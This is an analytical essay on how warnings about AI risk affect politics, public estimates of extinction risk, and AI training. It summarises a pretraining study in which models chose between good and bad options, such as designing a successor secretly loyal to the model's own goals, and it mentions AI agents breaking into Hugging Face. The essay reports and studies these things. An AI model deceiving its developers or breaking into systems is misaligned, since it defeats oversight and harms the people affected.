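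The clearer division is between the campaigners and much of the AI industry. The political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included major donors to AI safety work. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, says that money for the opposing camps has polarised the field. She thinks policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it, and should pay more attention to civil rights.

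Hickok's complaint is about money on both sides, so it doesn't show that the warnings themselves divided people. Companies would probably have fought strict regulation even if campaigners had only talked about bias. But the warnings may have helped opponents present regulation as the project of one small group linked to one company. To check whether this is affecting voters, pollsters could ask Democrats and Republicans the same question about AI risk before and after a major campaign and see whether the gap between them changed.

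### AI models that learn from stories about hostile AI

Warnings and science fiction about AI may also affect how AI systems behave. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. This text includes *Terminator* plot summaries, newspaper articles about rogue AI and research papers on how a model might deceive its makers. If a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on this text to predict how an AI would behave. Stories about hostile machines could therefore help produce a hostile model, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against the goals people intended.

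Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. The models were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Their main training text was about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) long.

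The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL, which required replacing about 9% of the text. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs misbehaving, and the other's described AIs behaving well in similar situations. The invented documents included research papers, news reports, science fiction and film plots.

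The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with a good and a bad option. In one, based on *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. For 2,671 of the situations, the researchers had generated documents about similar ones. They had generated none for the other 1,503, which tested whether the models had learned something more general.

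The table gives the share of bad choices before the models had any further training.

| What the model read | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices, which supports the hypothesis. But adding stories about misbehaving AIs had little effect. It raised bad choices from 45% to 51% on questions similar to the documents and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the rise could mean that the model had become more confused about the questions rather than more hostile. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they don't know how much two identically trained models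 would have differed. The drop to 9% is much harder to attribute to chance.

Before releasing a model, companies train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After the researchers did something similar and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model given extra stories about misbehaving AIs now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make it easier to train out later. However, the harm lasted in some versions that were given the stories only near the end of training.

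These results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave when it has tools and several hours to work. The models were too small for such tests, so they only picked between two written options. The further training was also simpler than what leading companies use, and its safety examples covered other problems, such as toxic language. The main comparisons mix fiction with news and technical writing, so they can't show whether *The Terminator* does more harm than a research paper. The model that had read little about AI may have chosen well because it didn't understand what an AI could gain by cheating.

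The experiment gives campaigners little reason to stop warning the public. The invented documents in the first and longest stage of training contained about 5 billion tokens, roughly the length of 37,500 novels of 100,000 words each. A few thousand extra warnings would hardly change a model's training data. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, and many of the good examples described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. Developers can add such documents late in training, though in this study doing so lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The hopeful science fiction that the Future of Life Institute has paid for might therefore be useful as training data, even if people find it dull.

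### Which mechanisms have been measured

Only one of these six mechanisms, the effect of AI stories on language models, is supported here by a controlled experiment, which tested small models on invented questions. The evidence for acceleration is mainly the history of OpenAI, which is unusually well documented, but no one can rerun it without Bostrom's book to see what would have changed. Weiss-Blatt measured an exaggeration but not how much it reduced trust. The claims about advertising, distress and polarisation rely on individual cases and on statements from people with a stake in the dispute, although surveys or experiments could test all three.

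## What articles, videos and talks do to people's estimates of the risk

Since December 2022, researchers and campaign groups have tested whether news items, written arguments and live events change what people believe about AI risk. They usually ask people how likely AI is to cause human extinction, show them the material, then ask again. In most of these tests the average estimate rose by a few points, but none of the researchers reports checking later whether the rise lasted.

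### What a before-and-after comparison measures

A pre-post study is cheap, and because it compares people with themselves, it doesn't matter much if they start with very different views. Its weakness is that the second answer can change for several reasons at once:

change in the average = persuasion + demand + drift

People's estimates of the risk can change after they watch a video because of persuasion, demand effects or drift. Researchers want to measure persuasion. A demand effect is the pressure people feel to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who says 10%, watches a video warning of human extinction and then sees the same question again can guess that the researcher wants a higher number. Drift is any change that would have happened without the video, for example because people forgot their first answer or thought about the question for longer.

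A randomly chosen comparison group controls for drift, since both groups should drift equally. But if that group reads nothing, it doesn't control for demand, because its members have no hint about the answer the researcher hopes for. They would need to read a text that looks just as much like an attempt to persuade them, much as patients in a drug trial may get a placebo. Demand can also hide a real effect, because some people repeat their first answer to look consistent.

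Demand effects could have strongly influenced the results of one pilot study. *Effective AI Outreach*, which argues for a mass movement for AI safety, describes how Wilson gave 100 people, 20 of them his friends and relatives, one of four short texts about the danger. He asked whether the reading had affected their concern, but not how concerned they were beforehand. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", and 79% of participants picked one of those three, while 2% said they were less concerned.

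Wilson also reported a medium effect on concern, with a Cohen's f of 0.228. This statistic measures how much the averages of the four groups differed, so it can't show how far reading changed anyone's mind. With 100 people in four groups, chance would produce a value of about √(3/96), or 0.18, even if all four texts worked equally well. His value for support for regulation was 0.176, about the same as the value expected by chance.

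### The Existential Risk Observatory's two rounds

The Existential Risk Observatory tested news coverage in December 2022 and April 2023. Both tests are dated, because awareness at the time was far below its 2026 level. An item that introduced most viewers to the risk then would only remind many of them of it now.

In the first round of surveys for *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Georgiadis questioned ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group saw one item, such as a video billed as Elon Musk's "last warning", a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, or a 500-word Vox article explaining the danger. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

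Georgiadis also asked participants to list possible causes of extinction before and after they read or watched something about AI causing extinction. In the average survey, 40% of participants named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, with a range from 26% to 64% across surveys. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people moved AI down. Participants may also have listed AI only because they remembered it from what they had read or watched minutes earlier.

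Videos had more effect than articles, by 4.8 points on average. But the videos and articles had different authors and arguments, so the difference may have nothing to do with format. A fairer test would give some people a video and others its transcript.

In the second round, 350 Americans each saw one of seven items. The Observatory added a question about concern, rated from 0 to 10.

| Item | Newly named AI or ranked it higher | Rise in mean estimate, in points | Rise in mean concern |
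|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on a warning from an AI "godfather" | About 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
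| Fox News video on the White House's response | About 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's article, which called for shutting down the development of powerful AI, raised the average estimate the most. The Observatory reported that the article co-written by its director, Otto Barten, was one of the two that raised it the least.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. This explanation is plausible, but the outlets also carried different material. A video about the White House's response to concerns about AI may contain less about extinction than an article by Yudkowsky. A better test would show everyone the same text, with the Fox News logo for half and the CNN logo for the rest.

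The results also depend on who takes part. A commenter on the first round pointed out that 74% of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A sample of Fox News viewers might have produced the opposite ranking.

Most of these comparisons are also imprecise, with only 50 people per item. The gap between CNN's 48% and Fox's 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so chance could account for all of it. The gap between the four most effective items combined and the two from Fox is 19 points, give or take 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But that comparison leaves out the Time article, which came from a trusted outlet and was less effective.

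The Fox News video produced the smallest rise in concern but a fairly large rise in the average estimate. The Observatory thinks a few people with very high answers may have pulled the average up, because the median (the middle answer) barely moved. If 5 people out of 50 jump from 10% to 90% and the other 45 don't change their answers, the average rises by 8 points and the median stays the same. Readers therefore can't tell from the average alone how many people changed their answers, or by how much.

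### Written arguments, with and without replies

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls that the research group ran in 2024 with about 570 Americans in total. People estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to wipe out humanity or leave it substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate.

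In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would happen about 1% of the time. Those who lowered their estimates often called the argument fairly compelling. The results confused the researchers, who then noticed that they had listed counterarguments under every argument. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

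In the largest poll, of 500 people, estimates rose by an average of only about 1.3 points. 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. Chance would produce a gap that large between raised and lowered estimates roughly 7% of the time. The evidence that counterarguments lowered estimates is therefore a little stronger than the evidence that arguments alone raised them, even though it comes from only 40 people. Neither is conclusive, because AI Impacts compared separate polls and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments.

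One reader was embarrassed for humanity that adding counterarguments reversed the result so easily. The reader suggested testing whether a reply to each counterargument would bring people back to the views they held after the original argument alone. This matters for campaigns because anyone who hears a public warning about AI is likely to hear someone dismiss it too.

AI Impacts also included a text that served roughly as a placebo. Like the other ten texts, it was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did badly at raising estimates of the risk, as a placebo should, but two of the real arguments did even worse. People also rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though some may have meant that it was a good argument about music.

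The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, was the least effective at raising estimates. The text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, whereas the median participant had started at 11%, so many people would have had to lower their estimates to move toward the experts'. But in Wilson's pilot study, 80% of those who read about experts' concerns said they had become more concerned. The results may differ because the texts were different, or because Wilson asked people to judge their own change.

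The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing catastrophic tools or changes coming too fast. Arguments about AI as a second species or a rival agent were less effective. This ranking is tentative, because with 500 people split among eleven arguments, only about 45 read each one.

The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. They changed their estimates more often with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. They started with much lower estimates when they chose between buttons, including "under 1%" and "1–5%". AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors. Still, if switching from a slider to buttons changes estimates this much, a rise of one or two points after reading an argument is weak evidence that the argument changed people's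 views.

### A lecture at Harvard and a debate in Canada

The most recent pre-post study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, hosted the event. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 and raised common counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions for another 13.

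About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. These respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies go ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this is a move of only one range.

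These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and many were already alarmed. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, one that did not assume companies would be unimpeded, their median answer was 5%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the Harvard group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. After the talk, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%.

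The talk affected newcomers most. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, and none of them lowered theirs. The average rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, two lowered theirs, and the group's average fell by 4 points.

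Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are weak evidence of a downward trend. They suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human text may understand human goals better. Experts may also have heard everything before, in which case they had no reason to change their answers.

Participants described their prior knowledge only after the event. People whose estimates had just jumped might well have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were. Asking at the start would have avoided this.

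Chance is very unlikely to explain the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up. According to the paper, this result is 3,734 times more likely if about 83% of moves go up than if moves in both directions are equally common. But social pressure would also send most moves up, so the ratio can't distinguish it from persuasion. Kestin and Soares say that anonymous answers reduced the pressure but did not eliminate it. They also list self-selection and the reliance on a single event among the study's limitations.

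The result was different when both sides had speakers. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, took up the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell. Beforehand, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a swing of 3 points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

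The audience at Bengio and Tegmark's debate on existential risk from AI may not have changed its mind at all. Von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system broke down at the end, so people voted later by email, and nobody knows how many did. If nobody had changed their mind, but 50% of sceptics and 44% of supporters had replied, support for the motion would still have dropped from 67% to 64%. Von Wendt, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, thinks the true swing against them could also have been larger, because a show of hands behind the stage looked almost tied.

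Both audiences chose to attend, and neither event had a comparison group. The debate result is still consistent with the AI Impacts polls, where people became less worried when they also read the case against worrying. Kestin's counterarguments didn't have this effect at Harvard, perhaps because Soares could answer each one and no opponent was there to argue back.

### Experiments with a comparison group

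For her Oxford master's dissertation, Johanna, who posted a summary under her first name, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about the risks of AI, and the fourth was a control group. She asked about the risk only afterwards, so participants had no earlier answer to adjust or defend.

The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk most, followed by the mixed one. Among readers of the frightening article, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on this difference is about 4 percentage points. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect. Campaigners who make a warning more frightening may therefore gain less than they expect.

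Johanna advises caution, since this was her first study of the kind and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Barten's organisation commented that, with only one article for each emotion, some other property of the articles could have caused the differences. The hopeful article, for example, described efforts to reduce the risk, which could have reassured readers whatever the article's tone.

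In May 2024, 3,165 Americans took part in a larger experiment, which *Science Communication* published in 2025. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read one on its risks, and a control group read only a definition. The risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article raised it by 0.24. The risk article also made people slightly less confident in science as a way of solving problems.

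The article covered AI in general and warned about errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the experiment can't show how an argument about extinction changes estimates of extinction. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This left 829 and 877 readers in the two article groups, compared with 1,330 people in the control group, who weren't given an article. If the groups started out the same size, more than a third of the readers were removed. Those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which could account for part of the difference.

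One sentence has much less effect than a whole article. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, the 2021 experiment with pictures of Skynet and friendly robots, some people read that AI could "spell the end of humanity". About 55% of them supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such statement and 59% of those who read a positive one. The pictures by themselves made no difference, even those of menacing machines from films. But in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction, reading five headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it.

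None of the newer work fills the gap. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but it was about jobs and the economy. The Engagious focus groups had no randomly assigned comparison group.

### The results side by side

| Study | Design | Sample | Result | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) | Random assignment, with a group that read no message | National online survey, U.S. | Support for AI 55% after a negative sentence, 58% without one | Straight after |
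| *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (December 2022) | Pre-post, no comparison group | 500 Americans and Dutch | Mean estimate up from 13.5% to 20.3% | Straight after |
| Existential Risk Observatory (April 2023) | Pre-post, no comparison group | 350 Americans | Mean estimate up 4 to 11 points, depending on the item | Straight after |
| Munk Debates (June 2023) | Votes before and after | Debate audience | Agreement down from 67% to 64% | By email after the debate |
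| AI Impacts (2024) | Pre-post, with one dummy argument | 500 Americans in the main poll | Mean estimate up 1.3 points | Straight after |
| Johanna | Random assignment, control group | 1,200 Americans | Risk "extremely high" for 9% after a frightening article, 2% in control group | Straight after |
| *Science Communication* experiment (May 2024) | Random assignment, control group | 3,165 Americans | Support for AI down 0.67 on a 7-point scale after article on risks | Straight after |
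| Wilson | Four texts at random, no control group | 100 people, 20 of them friends or family | 79% said they were more concerned | Straight after |
| Kestin and Soares (March 2026) | Pre-post, no comparison group | 89 people at a book talk | Mean estimate up from 50.5% to 56.9% | Straight after |

The pre-post studies asked for a probability but had no control group that read nothing. Johanna included such a group and also asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within 5 and 10 years. Her groups differed on those questions too, but her summary gives figures only for the seven-point rating. The results in the table therefore don't give a reliable estimate of how many percentage points a warning adds to people's probability estimates.

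### What a rise of 5 to 10 points means

A rise from 1% to 7% is a much bigger change of mind than a rise from 50% to 56%, so comparing odds is fairer than comparing percentage points. In the Observatory's first round, viewers' estimates rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Their odds rose from 0.156 (0.135/0.865) to 0.255, a factor of about 1.6. The odds rose by a factor of 1.3 for the Harvard audience and about 1.07 for AI Impacts' readers.

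The newcomers at Harvard probably started near 50%, like the rest of the audience, because Kestin and Soares found no significant link between prior knowledge and first estimates. A rise of 12 points from 50% multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which is similar to the change among the Observatory's viewers. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the method is rough because it uses averages instead of each person's answers. But both groups were fairly new to the subject and seem to have treated what they heard as mild evidence of danger, with few people converted in the way campaigners hope or critics fear.

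The questions also differed. The Observatory asked about extinction within a century, while Kestin and Soares set no time limit and included a permanent loss of power. Someone who came away from the talk thinking that AI would leave humans alive but powerless could have raised their estimate on the Harvard question but not on the Observatory's.

A rise straight after exposure shows that people can take in an argument about extinction and that many don't reject it outright. This is useful to know because some advocates feared that the subject sounded too much like a film for anyone to listen. But the rise can't show how much of the change is sincere. If 2 points of the Observatory's 6.8-point rise came from participants trying to please, persuasion would account for 4.8, but if 5 points did, it would account for only 1.8, and the data don't favour either figure.

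Researchers could estimate the demand effect directly by telling a random half of participants that the video is expected to make people more worried, telling the other half that it is expected to make them less worried, and then showing everyone the same video. If the two halves gave nearly the same answers afterwards, the wish to please the researchers probably had little effect on those answers.

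### Whether the change lasts

The Observatory didn't measure how long its effects lasted. It reports that about half of a measured effect tended to persist in previous research, but doesn't specify the period in its summary. If half persisted here too, 3.4 of the first round's 6.8 points would have remained. That estimate may be too high, because some of the original rise could have been a demand effect, which would disappear once people stopped thinking about the researcher. It could also be too low if people went on to read more about AI or kept seeing it in the news.

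Researchers on other subjects do question participants again later. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment in which people watched a three-minute video or talked to a chatbot about immigration policy, then gave their opinions immediately and again five weeks later. If individual estimates of AI risk have a standard deviation of 25 points, a similar study would need only about 800 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of 3.5 points at the follow-up (2 × 2.8² × 25²/3.5²), not counting those who fail to come back.

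The follow-up should also record what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had people talk to AI models about political topics, then measured their attitudes and actions such as donating a bonus payment to charity. The conversations changed behaviour, but their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour. If warnings about AI work the same way, the item that raises people's estimates the most may not be the one that gets them to write to a legislator.

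## Whether concern becomes a political priority

People who become more worried about AI may still vote on other issues, such as the price of gas. In The Argument's poll of registered voters at the start of June 2026, 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two.

While 27% of voters thought extinction likely, only about 2% of voters both thought so and put AI among their top two priorities. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2/27), compared with just over 5% of other voters (about 4/73). Rounding could move either rate by a few points, but people who expected extinction were apparently little more likely than others to make AI a priority. About two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI hadn't called extinction likely, so they were presumably concerned about something else,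 such as jobs.

A voter allowed only two choices can reasonably leave out a danger she believes in. The question gave no time frame, so she may expect extinction in a century and be more worried about this month's rent. She may also think nobody can prevent it, or see no difference between the candidates on AI.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affect their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where he says polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but not how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Similarly, the share of Americans who were very concerned about energy prices rose from 43% in January 2026 to 74% by early October, after months of war with Iran, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*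 (2026).

The national debt is an example of a problem that voters give low priority because they don't feel it. *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026) reports that 13% of registered voters put the debt and government spending among their top three issues, compared with 46% for inflation. The government had just spent more in a year on interest than on defence. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels price rises, but people don't think about debt in their daily lives.

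Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would move AI up the list, which in the case of superintelligence might be too late.

### From 1% to 56% in one election

*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November, with 44% of voters calling it very important to their vote. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

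A week after the vote, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. Mills (2026) quotes him in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* but doesn't give the wording of the question or the sample size.

| Poll | When in 2026 | What voters answered about | Result for AI |
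|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June | Their two top issues | 6% |
| Pew (Hartig) | Published 8 October | How important each of 16 issues was to their vote | 44% very important |
| NBC exit poll (Free Press Journal) | November | How much AI and data centers counted in their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| Cygnal (Mills) | After the election | What drove their vote | 1% |

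These results are compatible. Suppose every voter considers 8 of 16 issues very important. If a pollster asks about each issue separately, an average of 50% of voters will call each one very important. If voters have to choose just one, the average falls to about 6% (1/16), and an issue that many people rank fifth gets almost nothing. The CBS exit poll produced both patterns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but that when voters picked a single top issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

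Other autumn surveys also ranked AI somewhere in the middle. Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026) reports a September Emerson poll in which AI regulation was among the most important factors in people's votes, though the Iran war ranked highest. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin, data centers ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Pew found that 50% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, about the same as the 48% very concerned about people being unable to find jobs.

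None of these polls repeats The Argument's question, so they can't show whether AI moved up voters' lists over the summer. They also don't separate concern about extinction from other objections to AI. For example, an Ohio voter who told NBC that "AI and data centers" were crucial may have been thinking about her electricity bill rather than extinction.

### Which warnings people find most compelling

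*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors, is the fullest published test of what might move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. There were 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

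The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 × 15 × 4/18).

The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract a message's "least" picks from its "most" picks and divide by the number of times the message appeared. A message with 1,240 "most" picks and 532 "least" picks would score about 0.2, and one with equal numbers would score zero. Because the test forces people to choose, respondents can't rate everything as important.

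Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was lowest "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it was lowest or second-lowest for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Extinction messages came last, but the test can't show that they put people off, only that people found them less compelling than the others. The scores of all 18 messages are set to add up to zero, so some theme must come last even if every message would make people act. One badly written message can also lower a theme's average a lot. A line about an AI therapist who made a user doubt what was real lowered the mental health average, while the other two messages on that theme averaged about zero.

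Campaigners may also care more about a committed minority than about the average respondent. If 1 person in 100 would march because of extinction and 1 in 1,000 because of jobs, a campaign that needs marchers should talk about extinction, even if the other 99% prefer messages about jobs. The respondents also only predicted what might move them. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

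Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want to build a public movement on AI, so the paper argues for a strategy as well as reporting a test. But they also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so one would not expect them to want extinction to score low.

### Three explanations for the low score

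Trippenbach and his co-authors offer three psychological reasons why the risk of extinction doesn't mobilise people. They took all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by avoiding the subject and defending what they already believe. A message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would therefore get people's attention and then make them dismiss it.

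The test results give reasons to doubt this explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, although these weapons also kill people in large numbers. The children theme came second, even though participants in focus groups on it kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. People may well avoid thinking about their own deaths, but that doesn't explain why one deadly subject scored so much better than another. Researchers at 21 laboratories also tried to reproduce one of the theory's best-known results, in a project called Many Labs 4, and failed.

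The paper's next explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold (2⁹) in three years. Someone who expects it to gain only as much every four months as it did in the first four would predict a tenfold increase. Such a person might find a scenario like *AI 2027* absurd, because most of the change comes in the last few months.

This could help explain why most voters consider extinction unlikely. It explains less well why a quarter of voters think extinction is likely but give it a low priority, unless they also believe it is far away. A researcher could test the explanation by showing half of a sample the growth worked out month by month, then checking whether that half ranks AI higher than the other half does.

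The remaining explanation is that runaway AI has no connection to anyone's experience. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and this explanation extends that finding to politics. Survey results on jobs seem to fit it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

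A personal stake can't fully explain why people responded to the messages about jobs and children. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly, though most Americans of that age have retired, and people without children ranked the children theme second. It may matter more whether people can picture the victim, such as a grandson who can't find work or a lonely teenager with a chatbot, whereas they have seen a superintelligence take over only in films.

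The authors treat nuclear war as an exception. They credit *The Day After* with changing opinion and policy in 1983, which they say was possible because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The film is a poor example, since surveys at the time found that it changed few opinions on defence. The broader point still holds, because the movement against nuclear weapons was already huge. In June 1982, hundreds of thousands of people demanded disarmament in New York's Central Park, and that November most of the states that voted on a freeze of nuclear arsenals approved it.

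This history is evidence that the prospect of mass death can mobilise people, and it is consistent with the idea that they need to be able to picture it. It also suggests that AI messages could rank differently if people had an event to point to. Trippenbach's team ran their test nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Repeating it with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk still ranks last.

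### Starting with jobs and ending with catastrophe

Engagious held its focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women met separately, and participants used a dial to rate each script as they listened.

Engagious recommends a four-step script. It begins with current problems, including jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children, followed by the story of the Hugging Face break-in, future catastrophes, and what government should do. The researchers had planned to win people's trust with familiar problems before raising catastrophe. They hadn't expected to need a real incident in between to make the later warnings believable.

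The second script acknowledged that the story sounded like science fiction or Hollywood, and participants responded by naming *2001*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the script gave them a familiar reference point. Films may therefore help people make sense of a real event, though participants may have named these titles only because the script brought up science fiction and Hollywood.

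Engagious agrees with Trippenbach's team that campaigners should start with what already bothers people, but they differ on whether campaigners should then raise extinction. There is little evidence for the order of the script, because Engagious doesn't report testing any other. A group that heard about Hugging Face first and jobs last might have been just as convinced.

Even in the first round, when warnings about catastrophe had little effect, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. If voters respond in the same way, campaigners may not need to convince them about extinction to get support for rules that would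 reduce the risk. But participants were responding to a script written to persuade them, and they didn't have to give anything up to support a policy in a focus group.

Engagious also played participants an optimistic script about AI, but they didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. A well-funded opponent would presumably write a more persuasive script.

The report doesn't name the client or give the number of participants or the dial scores. Focus groups can show which words confuse people and which objections they raise. For example, "AI is making people dumber" failed because participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. "Dehumanizing" worked better. But focus groups are no good for estimating how many voters agree. If 32 people took part in a round, even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage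 points, and people in a group also influence each other.

### What people did

Polls are a poor measure of political action because answering them takes little effort. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, but saying so didn't require them to give up their time or withhold a vote from their party. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter online, but signing takes only a minute and doesn't show that someone would call a legislator or join a protest.

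The November 2026 ballot measures are much better evidence of action. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). They approved 27 restrictive measures or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of large projects.

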